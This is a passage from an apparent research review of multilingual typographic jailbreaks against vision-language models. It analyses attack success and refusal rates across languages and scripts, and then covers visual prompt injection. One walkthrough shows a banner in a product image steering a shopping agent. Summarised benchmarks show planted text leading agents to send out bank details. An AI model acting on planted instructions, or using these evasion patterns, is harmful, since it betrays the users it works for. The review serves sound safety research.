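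Refusals did not rise as unsafe answers fell, which suggests that safety training wasn't what stopped these requests. The models instead described scenes that weren't there or wrote incoherent text.

Another example put text about tax evasion over a picture of a city street. The English answer gave advice on avoiding detection. The Arabic answer described a crowded restaurant, and the Russian one described the street and said that the image contained no text. The Chinese answer explained how to watch passers-by discreetly, so the model had probably misread the phrase. The Turkish answer correctly said the text was about tax evasion, but then only described the picture. These are probably Parrot's answers, because all five languages are among its six and PALO doesn't cover Turkish.

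The Turkish reply is neither a refusal nor an unsafe answer, even though the model had read the words. Malik and colleagues use examples like these to explain their results but don't report how often each kind of failure occurred. In some of the replies they attribute to poor reading, the model may therefore have read the text and failed afterwards.

### Separating reading from compliance

A request in an image normally succeeds only if the model reads it and then complies:

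$$P(\text{unsafe answer}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{comply} \mid \text{read})$$

"Read" here means recovering enough of the words to understand the request. The table applies the formula to two invented models. For the last column, suppose a model refuses every request it reads but doesn't comply with.

| Model | Requests read | Compliance with requests read | Unsafe answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
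| A | 10% | 40% | 4% | 6% |
| B | 95% | 4.2% | 4% | 91% |
| A with better reading | 95% | 40% | 38% | 57% |

Models A and B have the same unsafe rate, but for different reasons. If A could read as well as B and nothing else changed, its unsafe rate would rise from 4% to 38%. Even perfect reading would raise B's rate only to 4.2%. Refusal rates distinguish the two models, and PALO's near-zero refusal rates in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu make it look much more like A.

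Malik and colleagues similarly expect many of these failures to become unsafe answers as models learn to read more scripts. But the 38% assumes that A keeps complying with 40% of the requests it reads. The requests it could already read may have been unusually short or common, and it might respond differently to the rest. Developers might also add safety training while improving reading, which would lower compliance. On the other hand, a model that gets better at writing Arabic might finish instructions it previously abandoned in a loop of repeated words.

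Compliance can also vary between languages when reading isn't an issue. *Minionese* (2026) tested typed requests and found two kinds of failure. In languages with very little training data, and when requests in non-Latin languages were transliterated into a different script, models often didn't clearly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally. In languages with somewhat more data, they typically did distinguish them, but the signal was too weak to trigger a refusal. A model that learned to read all these languages equally well would probably still comply at different rates.

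The formula also leaves out unsafe answers to requests that the model didn't read. A fuller version adds them:

$$P(\text{unsafe}) = P(\text{read})\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{read}) + P(\text{not read})\,P(\text{unsafe} \mid \text{not read})$$

The second term is usually small but not necessarily zero in MM-SafetyBench. The Chinese answer about watching passers-by could count as unsafe even though the request was about taxes. A model that understands only the general topic might also give legal, financial or health advice that counts as unsafe. Differences of a few points between very low rates are therefore hard to interpret.

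### How much of the failure comes from the vision encoder?

Malik and colleagues say the rates for non-English writing are low mainly because the vision encoder rarely parses it. But they acknowledge in their limitations section that they can't tell whether a failure starts in the encoder, the connector or the language model.

The typed results show that the encoder can't fully explain the low unsafe rates. PALO's unsafe rate for typed Urdu was 4%, which did not exceed its highest rate for Urdu, Hindi and Bengali in images. PALO barely understands typed Urdu, so its unsafe rate would probably stay low even if it read Urdu in images perfectly. The same applies to Bengali, where the typed rate was 6%. The comparison isn't exact, because the typed version contains the whole request while the typographic version splits it between the image and the prompt.

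Malik and colleagues also ran a mixed-language test, in which they kept the harmful words in the image in the original language but typed the question in English. Attacks then succeeded more often in several languages. The researchers suggest that the models understood the English question better and so followed the words in the image more reliably.

If that is right, the encoder must have passed on more than the original results suggested. CLIP receives only the image, so its output doesn't depend on the language of the question. If it had lost the Hindi words, an English question couldn't recover them. In PALO, the connector also works only from the image, so any improvement in following the words must come from the language model.

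In Parrot, the connector could contribute too, because it adjusts the image vectors to suit the typed prompt. Sun and colleagues designed it to do this because they thought that CLIP's vectors were biased towards English. The connector first produces image vectors *H*. It then compares the image with the prompt *t* and gives a weight *p<sub>i</sub>* to each of several small networks, or experts, *E<sub>i</sub>*. The language model receives:

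$$G = H + \alpha \sum_i p_i(H,t)\,E_i(H)$$

The number α controls the size of the adjustment. Changing the question from Turkish to English can change the weights, and therefore the vectors that reach the language model, even though the image is the same.

The increase may have other causes. With an English question, a model may answer in English, which it writes more fluently, and the judge may detect harm more reliably. The English question might also produce more unsafe answers regardless of the words in the image. Pairing it with harmless words in the same script would test this. If the unsafe rate rose just as much, the increase would be weak evidence that the model can read the script.

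*Centurio* (Geigle, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested reading more directly by asking models to name the labels in charts. The test covers English, four other languages in Latin script (German, Italian, Indonesian and Zulu) and six in other scripts (Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Russian and Thai). PALO, in the size that Malik and colleagues used, named 22.4% of the English labels and 2.7% of those in the other languages. This supports the view that PALO reads little besides English.

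Parrot named no labels in any language, including English, yet its unsafe rate reached 39% for English words in images. It may have struggled with the naming task itself, since it also did very badly at writing English captions. Or it may understand the gist of a phrase that it can't transcribe, as LLaVA apparently did with an image of a harmful request. A naming test can therefore underestimate how much harmful text a model understands.

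Geigle and colleagues also trained their own models, which shows how much each part contributes. These models combined Google's SigLIP encoder with Phi 3.5, a small language model from Microsoft. The table gives the share of labels each model named correctly. The OCR images are artificial pictures of text in 100 languages. Half of them are in English, except in the last row, where the researchers used more images in non-Latin scripts and fewer in Latin ones.

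| Training | English | Four other languages in Latin script | Six languages in other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without OCR images | 41.8% | 23.1% | 0.2% |
| With OCR images, encoder frozen | 47.2% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| With OCR images, encoder trained | 53.8% | 41.8% | 7.1% |
| More OCR images in other scripts, encoder trained | 54.6% | 41.0% | 9.9% |

With the encoder frozen, training raised the score for non-Latin scripts from 0.2% to 3.5%, so the connector and language model must have learned to use information the encoder already provided. Training the encoder on the same images doubled the score to 7.1%, so the encoder was clearly part of the problem too. Even in the last row, the model read Latin script about four times as well as the other scripts. Geigle and colleagues suspect that closing this gap would take far more images of text.

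A strongly multilingual language model doesn't solve the problem by itself either. Maya, another model trained on PALO's ten languages, combines SigLIP with one such language model, Aya-23. It named 14.6% of the English labels and 1.8% of the others. Maya differs from PALO in several ways, but the result suggests that much of the difficulty arises before the image vectors reach the language model, or from how the language model learned to use them.

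Sun and colleagues found that the encoder can also affect the language of the answer. A LLaVA-style model with OpenAI's CLIP mixed English into its replies to Chinese prompts, while one with Chinese-CLIP replied properly in Chinese. Their example used typed prompts, so it doesn't show whether Chinese-CLIP would help a model read harmful Chinese text in an image.

The wording of a failed answer is weak evidence about its cause. Karamolegkou and colleagues found that similar transcription errors can depend on the image to very different degrees. An invented street scene might likewise come from an encoder that lost the letters or a language model that didn't use them. Supplying the correct text alongside the image, as Gao and colleagues did with harmless questions, would test this more directly. If PALO then answered or refused Hindi requests, poor reading had been the main obstacle. If its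 replies were still irrelevant, it probably couldn't interpret the Hindi even as text.

### Script or language?

Malik and colleagues contrast English with "non-English scripts", but French, Spanish and Turkish use almost the same letters as English. Results for these languages could show whether unfamiliar letters or unfamiliar words cause the fall in unsafe answers. The paper plots their typographic results but doesn't discuss them separately, and it quotes figures for PALO's fall only for Bengali, Hindi and Urdu.

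French and Spanish would be especially informative to test because PALO often complied with typed requests in both. If it complied about as often when the words were in an image, the low rates for Hindi and Urdu would seem to come from script, language or both. If it stopped complying, an unfamiliar alphabet or a poor grasp of the language would not convincingly explain why. The encoder might instead have learned the shapes of whole English words, which would fit the evidence that CLIP learned to read by matching images with mainly English captions.

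Geigle and colleagues' results for PALO suggest that familiarity with the alphabet isn't enough. Its 2.7% score is an average over ten languages, four of which use Latin script. Even if it scored zero in the other six, its average for those four would be at most 6.8%, less than a third of its score in English. PALO wasn't trained on German, Italian, Indonesian or Zulu, though, so it may do better in French and Spanish, which it was trained on.

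Script still matters a great deal. One of Geigle and colleagues' models, trained without OCR images, named 15% of the labels in Zulu but none in Arabic or Chinese. Their classification lists Zulu as a low-resource language and puts Arabic and Chinese in the highest of five resource tiers, so the model evidently benefited from Zulu's Latin letters. With OCR training that included the encoder, the same design reached 36% in Zulu and 14% in Arabic, but zero in Chinese.

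Models appear to read familiar words in a familiar script most easily, followed by unfamiliar words in a familiar script, and then unfamiliar scripts. In safety tests, the model must also understand the words. Parrot complied with only 11% of typed Turkish requests, so a low rate for Turkish words in images could reflect its weak Turkish rather than difficulty reading the letters. In the tax evasion example, it apparently read the Turkish phrase but did not act on it.

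Punjabi could separate these causes more fully than comparing different languages can, because people write it in three scripts. Researchers could compare images of the same harmful phrase in Gurmukhi, Shahmukhi and Latin letters. They would also need to test typed versions in each script, because Latin letters might make the text easier for the encoder to read but harder for the language model to understand. Singh and colleagues found that most models did worse on typed Punjabi in Latin letters than in Gurmukhi.

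### Does Qwen3-VL understand and refuse?

Qwen3-VL's unsafe rate for words in images ranged from 5% to 16% across language combinations, without the sharp drop outside English. Its lowest rate was above PALO's highest in Bengali, Hindi and Urdu. Safety-by-failure predicts this, since a model that understands more requests has more chances to comply.

Qwen3-VL also refused between 4% and 21% of the requests. Malik and colleagues call these refusal rates substantial and conclude that the model reads harmful text in several scripts and refuses it. That is a reasonable explanation of the refusals, but they are a small share of the replies. At most 16% of replies were unsafe answers and at most 21% were refusals, so at least 63% in every combination were neither, and the share could be as high as 91%.

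Some of these replies may be appropriate. If the typed prompt lets the model describe the writing, it can do so without giving harmful help. For a question about health or law, a suitable answer might be general information and advice to see a professional. But this group would also include irrelevant or meaningless replies, because the judge marks them as safe. Qwen3-VL may produce fewer of them than PALO, but the published rates don't show how many.

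Qwen3-VL may still misread some of the text, since Kargaran and colleagues found that most models read fewer than ten scripts well. It is also unclear from the comparison with PALO which change made the difference. Malik and colleagues credit multilingual data throughout training, but Qwen3-VL also has a different vision encoder, connector and language model, and its developers may have done more safety training.

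Testing harmless requests as well would help researchers interpret the remaining replies. *How I Aligned Your Model* pairs harmful typed prompts with similar harmless ones to check whether models that refuse the former also refuse the latter. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, refused 32% to 45% of the harmless prompts, so its refusals partly reflect general caution. Researchers could render such pairs as images in each script. If a model answers the harmless Bengali request sensibly and refuses the harmful one, it has read both and told them apart. If it gives irrelevant answers to both, it probably hasn't understood either.

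## When models can read the language, gaps in refusal appear

PALO and Parrot gave few unsafe answers to harmful words in scripts that they could barely read. A model that reads more scripts is no longer protected by its failure to read them, so it has to refuse requests that it would otherwise have missed. Tests of models that read better often find that they refuse less reliably outside English, though this isn't true of every model or language.

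### Harm in the image and harm in the typed question

*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) contains 100,440 harmful pairs of images and typed questions in ten languages. In 49,440 pairs, the harmful content is in the image and the question seems harmless. In the other 51,000, the question is openly harmful and the image shows a harmless related scene, such as an office for a question about fraud. The researchers tested 11 open models with 2 to 12 billion parameters and used GPT-5 to judge the answers.

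They count only English and Chinese as high-resource languages. The other group contains Arabic, Finnish, French, German, Japanese, Norwegian, Russian and Spanish, although French and German have far more training data than Finnish or Norwegian.

When the harmful content was in the image, attacks succeeded more often in English and Chinese (34.39%) than in the other eight languages (31.72%). The pattern reversed when the harmful content was in the typed question, with success rates of 44.14% in English and Chinese and 47.94% in the other eight. The table shows attack success rates for each model family, averaged over the model sizes tested.

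| Model | Harm in image: English and Chinese | Harm in image: other eight | Harm in typed text: English and Chinese | Harm in typed text: other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 28.9% | 24.8% | 36.4% | 29.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 33.3% | 29.2% | 49.2% | 50.5% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 24.8% | 22.2% | 20.9% | 23.0% |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | 45.9% | 42.8% | 61.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 43.6% | 35.9% | 67.8% | 70.3% |
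| Qwen2.5-VL | 37.8% | 37.4% | 49.7% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | 26.4% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 35.7% |

Shi and colleagues give a different explanation for each pattern. A model must understand what an image contains before it can act on any harm in it, and models do this best in English and Chinese. A typed request skips this step, so the result depends more on refusal training, which is probably also strongest in English and Chinese. In one of their examples, a model misread an Arabic image about malware and gave an irrelevant answer. In another, a model refused a typed malware request in English but answered the same request in Arabic.

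The average gaps are three or four points, much smaller than the differences between models, and Gemma 3 has the opposite pattern for typed requests. The average gaps were still in the same direction when a second judge, Qwen-Guard, scored the answers.

The image results also cover more than reading, because a third of the images are pictures without writing. Another third show only a short harmful phrase, and the rest combine the two. Attacks succeeded 21.2% of the time with pictures alone, 35.5% with writing alone and 40.1% with both, but Shi and colleagues don't break these rates down by language. If language made no difference for the picture-only images, the 2.7-point gap would be about four points for images containing writing. But the language of the typed question changes too, so the picture-only results could also differ by language.

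It is also hard to tell why some attacks failed. The researchers report that models rarely refused harmless requests, but not how often they refused harmful ones. GPT-5 judged the answers using an English version of the typed question and the model's answer, without the image, so it could check whether an answer was harmful but not whether the model had read the phrase correctly.

The typed half is also complicated because, for three of the models, the researchers removed the harmless picture or replaced it with visual noise.

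| What accompanied the harmful typed question | English and Chinese | Other eight languages |
|---|---|---|
| No image | 19.1% | 28.2% |
| Visual noise | 34.4% | 36.3% |
| Related harmless picture | 43.8% | 47.9% |

Adding a related picture roughly doubled the success rate, whereas in the experiments described earlier, blank pictures made several models more cautious. This may be because many of these questions refer to their picture, so a model may give a confused answer when the picture is missing. The gap between the language groups was largest, at nine points, when there was no image, so the pictures do not cause the weaker refusal outside English and Chinese.

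### Script coverage matters more than the Latin alphabet

Shi and colleagues publish results for individual languages for one model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The last column below subtracts the image rate from the typed rate.

| Language | Harm in image | Harm in typed text | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 44.4% | 60.5% | 16 |
| Chinese | 43.3% | 63.4% | 20 |
| German | 41.0% | 66.2% | 25 |
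| Japanese | 40.0% | 67.7% | 28 |
| French | 38.7% | 68.7% | 30 |
| Finnish | 36.1% | 77.2% | 41 |
| Norwegian | 36.0% | 64.6% | 29 |
| Russian | 35.3% | 58.7% | 23 |
| Spanish | 34.0% | 61.1% | 27 |
| Arabic | 29.3% | 68.7% | 39 |

Chinese has almost the same image rate as English, and Japanese has a higher rate than four of the six languages written in Latin script, so Latin letters don't explain the image results. Arabic has the lowest image rate, but the model gave unsafe answers to typed Arabic requests more often than to typed English ones. It evidently understood Arabic and often complied, so the low image rate probably reflects difficulty reading the script.

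The two halves of the benchmark contain different requests, so the difference for a single language doesn't measure the effect of moving a request into an image. Comparing the differences across languages is more informative, because every language has translations of the same requests. English and Chinese have the smallest differences, and Finnish and Arabic have the largest. Finnish uses Latin letters, so its result fits the earlier evidence that encoders may struggle with unfamiliar words in a familiar script.

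OCR scores support this explanation for Arabic but not for every language. *Qwen2-VL* (2024), the developers' report on this model family, gives the 72-billion-parameter version's OCR accuracy as 70.7% in Arabic, 91.5% in German, 93.4% in Japanese, 94.1% in French and 97.2% in Russian. Arabic has both the lowest OCR score and the lowest attack success rate. Among the other four languages, however, attack success falls as OCR accuracy rises, and Russian has the best OCR score but the lowest success rate of the four. Russian also has the lowest success rate for typed requests, so the model may have been more cautious in Russian or less able to give a harmful answer.

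In *MLingualFC*, Makwana, Mamta and colleagues (2026) used flowcharts to separate reading from language more clearly. They took English flowcharts that break harmful tasks into steps and translated the text into five other languages with Google Translate. They gave the models either the flowchart with a harmless typed prompt or the same steps as typed text. They used three flowchart layouts, and another language model scored the answers. The table gives the success rate for typed steps, followed by the average for the three layouts.

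| Language | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Gemma 4 E4B | Pangea-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 30% / 80% | 2% / 21% | 20% / 60% |
| German | 34% / 83% | 2% / 52% | 36% / 45% |
| Hindi | 64% / 38% | 8% / 67% | 32% / 0% |
| Punjabi | 66% / 3% | 14% / 9% | 52% / 1% |

Pangea gave harmful answers to half of the typed Punjabi requests and almost none of the Punjabi flowcharts. Unlike PALO, which struggled even with typed Urdu and Bengali, Pangea clearly understood the language but mostly failed to read it from the image. If Pangea complied with 52% of the flowcharts it read, as it did with typed steps, a 1% success rate would mean it read only about one in forty. The true share could be lower, since Pangea complied more often with English flowcharts than with typed steps.

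Gemma 4, a small model that can read Hindi's non-Latin script, gave harmful answers to 67% of the Hindi flowcharts, three times its rate in English. It refused most typed Hindi requests, so its refusals in Hindi failed mainly when the steps were in an image. *MLingualFC* describes Hindi as one of the two languages with the lowest success rates across all models, but its own results contradict this.

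Qwen2.5-VL seems to have read the Hindi flowcharts only in part. In one example, it identified and refused a typed request about making a bomb. When the steps were in a flowchart, it wrote the Hindi word for "bomb" as "bam" and then gave instructions for bamboo craft. With another layout, it produced a plan for exam revision. In the bamboo response, the model apparently transcribed the sound of the word without recognizing its meaning, so it didn't identify a harmful request to refuse.

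The percentages imply only about 50 flowcharts per language, and the automated scores are less reliable in Punjabi. In Hindi, native speakers who rated Gemma 4's answers found nearly the same success rates as the automated judge. For one Punjabi layout, however, they found a rate of 2.1%, while the judge's was 14.9%. That gap is larger than the one to six points Makwana and colleagues report. Gemma 4's low Punjabi rate could come from poor reading, refusal or both.

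### When lost refusals become harmful answers

The strongest evidence of a gap in refusal comes from languages written in an alphabet that all the tested models can read. In *Beyond Words*, Derner and Batistič (2025) compared harmful requests in seven such languages, presented either as typed text or as text in an image with no other text from the user. They averaged the results over three random samples of 140 requests from an existing collection. GPT-4o judged separately whether each reply was a refusal and whether it was harmful. Each cell below gives the attack success rate for typed requests, then for images.

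| Language | GPT-4.1-mini | Llama 4 Scout | Qwen2-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% / 5% | 11% / 4% | 2% / 3% |
| Spanish | 1% / 10% | 2% / 4% | 1% / 2% |
| French | 1% / 13% | 4% / 8% | 1% / 4% |
| German | 2% / 19% | 5% / 5% | 4% / 7% |
| Czech | 1% / 15% | 4% / 19% | 2% / 22% |
| Slovenian | 2% / 21% | 5% / 22% | 9% / 29% |
| Valencian | 1% / 32% | 3% / 6% | 5% / 16% |

Images raised the success rate in 19 of the 21 combinations, though sometimes by only a percentage point. The rise was usually largest in Czech, Slovenian and Valencian, the languages with less training data. The success rate fell only for Llama 4 Scout in English, from 11% to 4%, while its refusal rate rose from 74% to 84%. This is similar to the negative modality gaps found for other models in English.

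The refusal rates show that misreading didn't determine whether most of these attacks succeeded. For GPT-4.1-mini in Slovenian, moving the request into an image lowered refusals from 79% to 54% and raised harmful answers from 2% to 21%. In Czech, its refusals fell and harmful answers rose by 14 points each. For Qwen2-VL-72B in Czech, refusals fell by 24 points and harmful answers rose by 20. Unlike PALO, these models evidently got enough from the image to respond to the request, but they refused it less often.

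Translation errors can't easily explain the larger effect in Slovenian or Valencian. Derner and Batistič used machine translation and checked only some of it, but the typed and image versions contained the same words. GPT-4.1-mini gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the typed requests in every language. The large differences between languages appeared only when the model had to read the text from an image.

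A model could recover the subject of a Slovenian question but miss the word that would have triggered a refusal. Alternatively, refusal training in Slovenian may be too weak to carry over to images, even if the model reads every word. Asking the models to transcribe the same images would help distinguish these explanations. The judge may also have inflated some rates, since it counted "inappropriate" replies as successful attacks, and a model given an image without instructions might just translate or repeat the offensive text.

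Adding a typed jailbreak instruction in English didn't always help the attacker. For GPT-4.1-mini, it lowered the success rate of image requests in six of the seven languages. In Valencian, the rate fell from 32% to 21%. The extra text may have made the attack easier to recognise.

These results conflict with those of Shi and colleagues, who found that harmful images usually worked best in English and Chinese. The results differ even between models from the same family. In English, the success rate was 44% for Qwen2-VL-7B in one study and 3% for Qwen2-VL-72B in the other. German, French and Spanish all had lower rates than English on the 7B model, while German and French had higher rates than English on the 72B model.

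The design of the requests probably explains some of the conflict. Lingua-SafetyBench splits each request between a short phrase or picture and a typed question, so the model has to connect the two. *Beyond Words* puts the whole request in the image, where the surrounding words can help a model work out a word it reads badly. The larger model was also safer overall and probably reads these languages better. When reading is no longer the main obstacle, differences in how often the model refuses requests in each language can determine which language has the highest success rate.

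The two studies also classify languages differently by resource level. *Beyond Words* puts German in its high-resource group, while *Lingua-SafetyBench* puts it in its lower-resource group. Statements about "low-resource languages" in one study therefore can't be applied to the other without checking which languages each group includes.

### Spanish and Japanese complicate the pattern

Attacks can also work less well in another language that models read easily. Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, translated the 363 attack scenarios from Van Doren and Ford's earlier study into Mexican Spanish and gave them to four commercial models, with and without images. Nine native speakers of each language rated every answer, and any rating above "not at all harmful" counted as a successful attack.

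| Model | English, with image | Spanish, with image | English, text only | Spanish, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.9% | 10.5% | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5 | 18.6% | 12.0% | 17.7% | 10.5% |
| Pixtral Large | 45.5% | 30.7% | 55.4% | 33.3% |
| Qwen Omni | 31.9% | 34.8% | 30.5% | 36.4% |

GPT-5 and Pixtral Large were safer in Spanish than in English, Claude barely changed, and Qwen Omni was somewhat more vulnerable. As a result, the most vulnerable model was Pixtral in English and Qwen Omni in Spanish. Because different people rated the two languages, a difference of a few points between them could reflect how strict the raters were. But this wouldn't have changed the order of the models if the raters were equally strict with each one.

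Poor reading probably doesn't explain the lower Spanish rates, since the drop was at least as large for GPT-5 and Pixtral when there was no image to read. Ford and colleagues suggest that safety training, which relies mostly on English feedback, is tuned to the rhetorical tricks used in English jailbreaks, such as role-play. However, if models were trained to recognise these tricks only in English, the tricks should work better in Spanish. Translation may have made the prompts less persuasive, or the models may have written less useful harmful answers in Spanish. Comparing refusals between languages would help to decide between these explanations, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

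Its main claim about images also has little bearing on typographic attacks. The researchers report that visual attacks became more effective in Spanish, but this refers to the 63 prompts with harmful pictures, not the 89 with text in the image. In English, the odds of success were 1.4 times as high for harmful pictures as for text in an image, a difference that could be due to chance. In Spanish, they were 2.2 times as high. The reported gain of 1.58 is the ratio of these two figures, so it shows that harmful pictures became more effective relative to embedded text, not that their success rate rose. Across all the prompts with images, the success rate fell from 26.7% in English to 22.6% in Spanish.

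In Japanese, the main loss was in usefulness. In *Multimodal Safety Evaluation of Vision-Language Models in Japanese*, Noe, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) paired typed statements and questions with photographs that made them harmful, and had people rate the answers as unsafe, safe but useless, or safe and useful. For Qwen3-VL, unsafe answers rose from 3.8% in English to 10.0% in Japanese, while safe and useful ones fell from 96.2% to 47.5%. The remaining Japanese answers were mostly short or irrelevant. The rise in unsafe answers is tentative because it amounts to five more replies across 80 prompts, and a single author rated the English replies.

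Another model in that study, LLM-JP-4-VL, gave fewer unsafe answers in Japanese, with the rate falling from 18.5% to 7.5%. But only 5% of its Japanese answers were useful, because it often replied with little more than "no". The lower rate is falsely reassuring in a different way from PALO's results, because LLM-JP-4-VL may recognise the danger and still give an answer that doesn't help the person asking.

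Noe and colleagues also examined 38 answers in which models plainly misidentified the photograph. Of these, 25 were safe but useless, four were safe and useful, and nine, almost a quarter, were unsafe. Some of the unsafe answers recommended a dangerous action other than the one the user had asked about. Misrecognition therefore usually prevents a harmful answer, but it can also lead to one. The same may be true when a model misreads a word, although results from photographs aren't direct evidence of that.

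### How risk changes as reading improves

Better reading raises the rate of unsafe answers only if safety doesn't improve enough to offset it. The three generations of Qwen models are a partial test of this, because both their reading and their safety improved.

From Qwen2-VL to Qwen2.5-VL, the success rate of typed attacks in the eight other languages fell from 70.3% to 56.6%. The success rate of harmful images in those languages rose slightly, from 35.9% to 37.4%, while in English and Chinese it fell by almost six points. These results are consistent with the newer models refusing more but also understanding more of the images.

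Qwen3-VL reversed the original image pattern, with attacks succeeding 26.37% of the time in English and Chinese and 29.84% in other languages. According to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, the model supports 39 languages besides English and Chinese, up from 10 in Qwen2.5-VL, and its OCR accuracy exceeds 70% in 32 of them.

Uneven safety training could also have caused the reversal, even if the models had not become better at reading. Between Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, the success rate of image attacks fell by 11 points in English and Chinese but only eight in the other languages, which reversed the order. Typed requests, which don't depend on reading images, show the same unevenness, with the gap between the groups growing from 2.5 points in Qwen2-VL to 7.0 in Qwen2.5-VL and 11.9 in Qwen3-VL.

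The averages also combine different model sizes. Qwen2-VL had versions with two and seven billion parameters, while Qwen3-VL had versions with two, four and eight billion. Size made a large difference within a generation. Qwen2.5-VL's overall success rate was 54.8% with three billion parameters and 38.2% with seven billion.

Three stronger models did not show the reversal.

| Model | Harm in image: English and Chinese | Harm in image: other eight | Harm in typed text: English and Chinese | Harm in typed text: other eight |
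|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 25.0% | 20.3% | 23.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.3% | 22.8% | 14.3% | 34.7% |
| Gemini 3 | 24.7% | 22.6% | 14.7% | 28.1% |

If improved reading alone had caused the reversal in the smaller Qwen3-VL models, the 32-billion-parameter version should probably show it too. But the published percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 150 image requests per language, far fewer than in the main experiment, so the two-point gaps for Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 3 could easily be chance. The gaps of 20 and 13 points for typed requests are too large to be chance.

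Group averages may also hide changes in individual scripts. *All-in-One Multilingual Scene Text Recognition with Script-aware Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B reads Arabic about as well as German, with scores of 79.4 and 79.3 out of 100. Arabic images should therefore no longer have the disadvantage they had with Qwen2-VL-7B. Shi and colleagues don't publish this model's results by language, so it is unclear whether Arabic attacks became more successful.

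Newer models don't always read better, either. In the same OCR comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra scored 59.8 in Arabic, while the much older GPT-4o scored 72.3. If the newer model gives fewer unsafe answers to Arabic images, that could be partly because it reads Arabic less well.

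## Visual prompt injection by instructions planted in images

In the tests described so far, whoever supplied the image also wanted the harmful answer. In visual prompt injection, a third party plants text in an image, and the model reads it while doing a task for someone who doesn't know it is there. The attack matters most for agents, which are models connected to software that lets them click, type, open files or steer a vehicle, because it can cause harmful actions, such as sending a private file to a stranger, as well as bad answers.

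### One stream for data and commands

A person who reads "turn left" usually knows whether it comes from a road sign, a passenger or an advertisement. A VLM has much less information about the source, because the vectors it gets from an image don't record who wrote the words in the image.

Developers can label text input by source, for example as the user's message or the contents of a web page, and train the model to give the user's message more weight. This works less well for images, because a single screenshot may contain the user's document, a program's buttons and a stranger's advertisement, all under one label. The model has to infer who wrote what from position, wording and context, and the attacker controls some of those clues.

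A model can't ignore all writing in images. An agent has to read menus and error messages to use a computer, and a self-driving car has to obey stop signs, which are written commands from a third party. The model therefore has to judge which written instructions have authority over its task, which is harder than detecting that an image contains an instruction.

### From planted text to an unwanted click

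Suppose a user asks an agent to add the cheapest desk lamp from an online shop to the basket. A seller has used a banner in its product picture to ask AI shopping assistants to add a pair of socks too.

1. The agent's software opens the page, takes a screenshot and sends it to the model along with the user's request and a record of earlier actions.
2. The vision encoder turns the whole screenshot into vectors, so the banner reaches the language model together with the lamps and their prices.
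3. The language model chooses the next action. The banner is about shopping and asks for something the agent can do, so the model may treat it as part of the job and write a command to add the socks.
4. The software carries out the click. Unless it has a separate safeguard, it doesn't check whether the user wanted socks.
5. The next screenshot shows socks in the basket, and the record now lists adding them as one of the agent's own actions. The model may then go on to the lamp as if nothing were wrong.

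*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same sequence with higher stakes. A user asks for the cheapest pair of glasses, and text on the page leads the agent to find the user's bank details on the computer and enter them in a form. The attacker doesn't need to know the user's task or which model the agent runs on. They only need to leave the text where agents are likely to come across it, such as in an advertisement, an email or a chat message.

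The attack can fail at several points:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{seen})\,P(\text{read} \mid \text{seen})\,P(\text{adopted} \mid \text{read})\,P(\text{completed} \mid \text{adopted})$$

Most tests ensure that the agent sees the text, so they measure only the other three factors. A low success rate is ambiguous, as it is for jailbreaks, because an agent that doesn't act on the text may have recognised the attack or failed to read it.

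### Why refusal training helps little

Refusal training teaches a model to decline requests with harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions, which are dangerous whoever asks for them. Attaching a file to an email is harmful only if the user didn't want it sent, so a planted instruction to do so may look just like thousands of legitimate ones. The refusal vector described earlier comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so there is little reason to expect an instruction to buy socks or turn left to produce a strong signal along it.

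Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* that training a model to block dangerous content, such as how to build a weapon, doesn't stop injection because the model is following the instructions it received. Cao and colleagues note that most guard models, which screen for unsafe content, target jailbreaks rather than malicious tasks that resemble normal computer use.

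Agents seem especially likely to follow a planted instruction when it fits the user's task. Cao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro two harmless jobs in an email inbox that also contained a planted instruction. The agent attempted the attacker's task 96.7% of the time when asked to reply to emails, but 16.7% of the time when asked to summarise them. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send one more may not stand out. The comparison covers only one model and one platform.

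### Agents that use computers and browsers

VPI-Bench contains 306 test cases on working copies of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, an email service and Messenger. The attacker's text appears in pop-ups on the first three, and in emails or chat messages on the other two. In about a fifth of the cases, the attacker tries to extract private information. In a quarter, the attacker tries to make the agent do something unauthorised, such as changing files, and in the rest, the attacker tries to do both.

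Cao and colleagues tested computer-use agents, which can control the whole machine, including its files, and browser agents, which work only with web pages. Three language models judged by majority vote whether the agent attempted the malicious task and whether it completed it. Their verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completions. Each table cell gives the share of tasks attempted, then the share completed, averaged over three runs.

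| Agent and model | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 6% / 4% | 18% / 12% | 1% / 0% | 54% / 51% | 46% / 45% |
| Computer use, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 48% / 32% | 59% / 37% | 19% / 17% | 59% / 46% | 39% / 37% |
| Browser, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 98% | 100% / 97% | 23% / 17% | 42% / 37% |
| Browser, GPT-5 | 100% / 97% | 100% / 84% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 77% | 57% / 50% |
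| Browser, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% / 97% | 100% / 84% | 95% / 84% | 87% / 73% | 57% / 47% |

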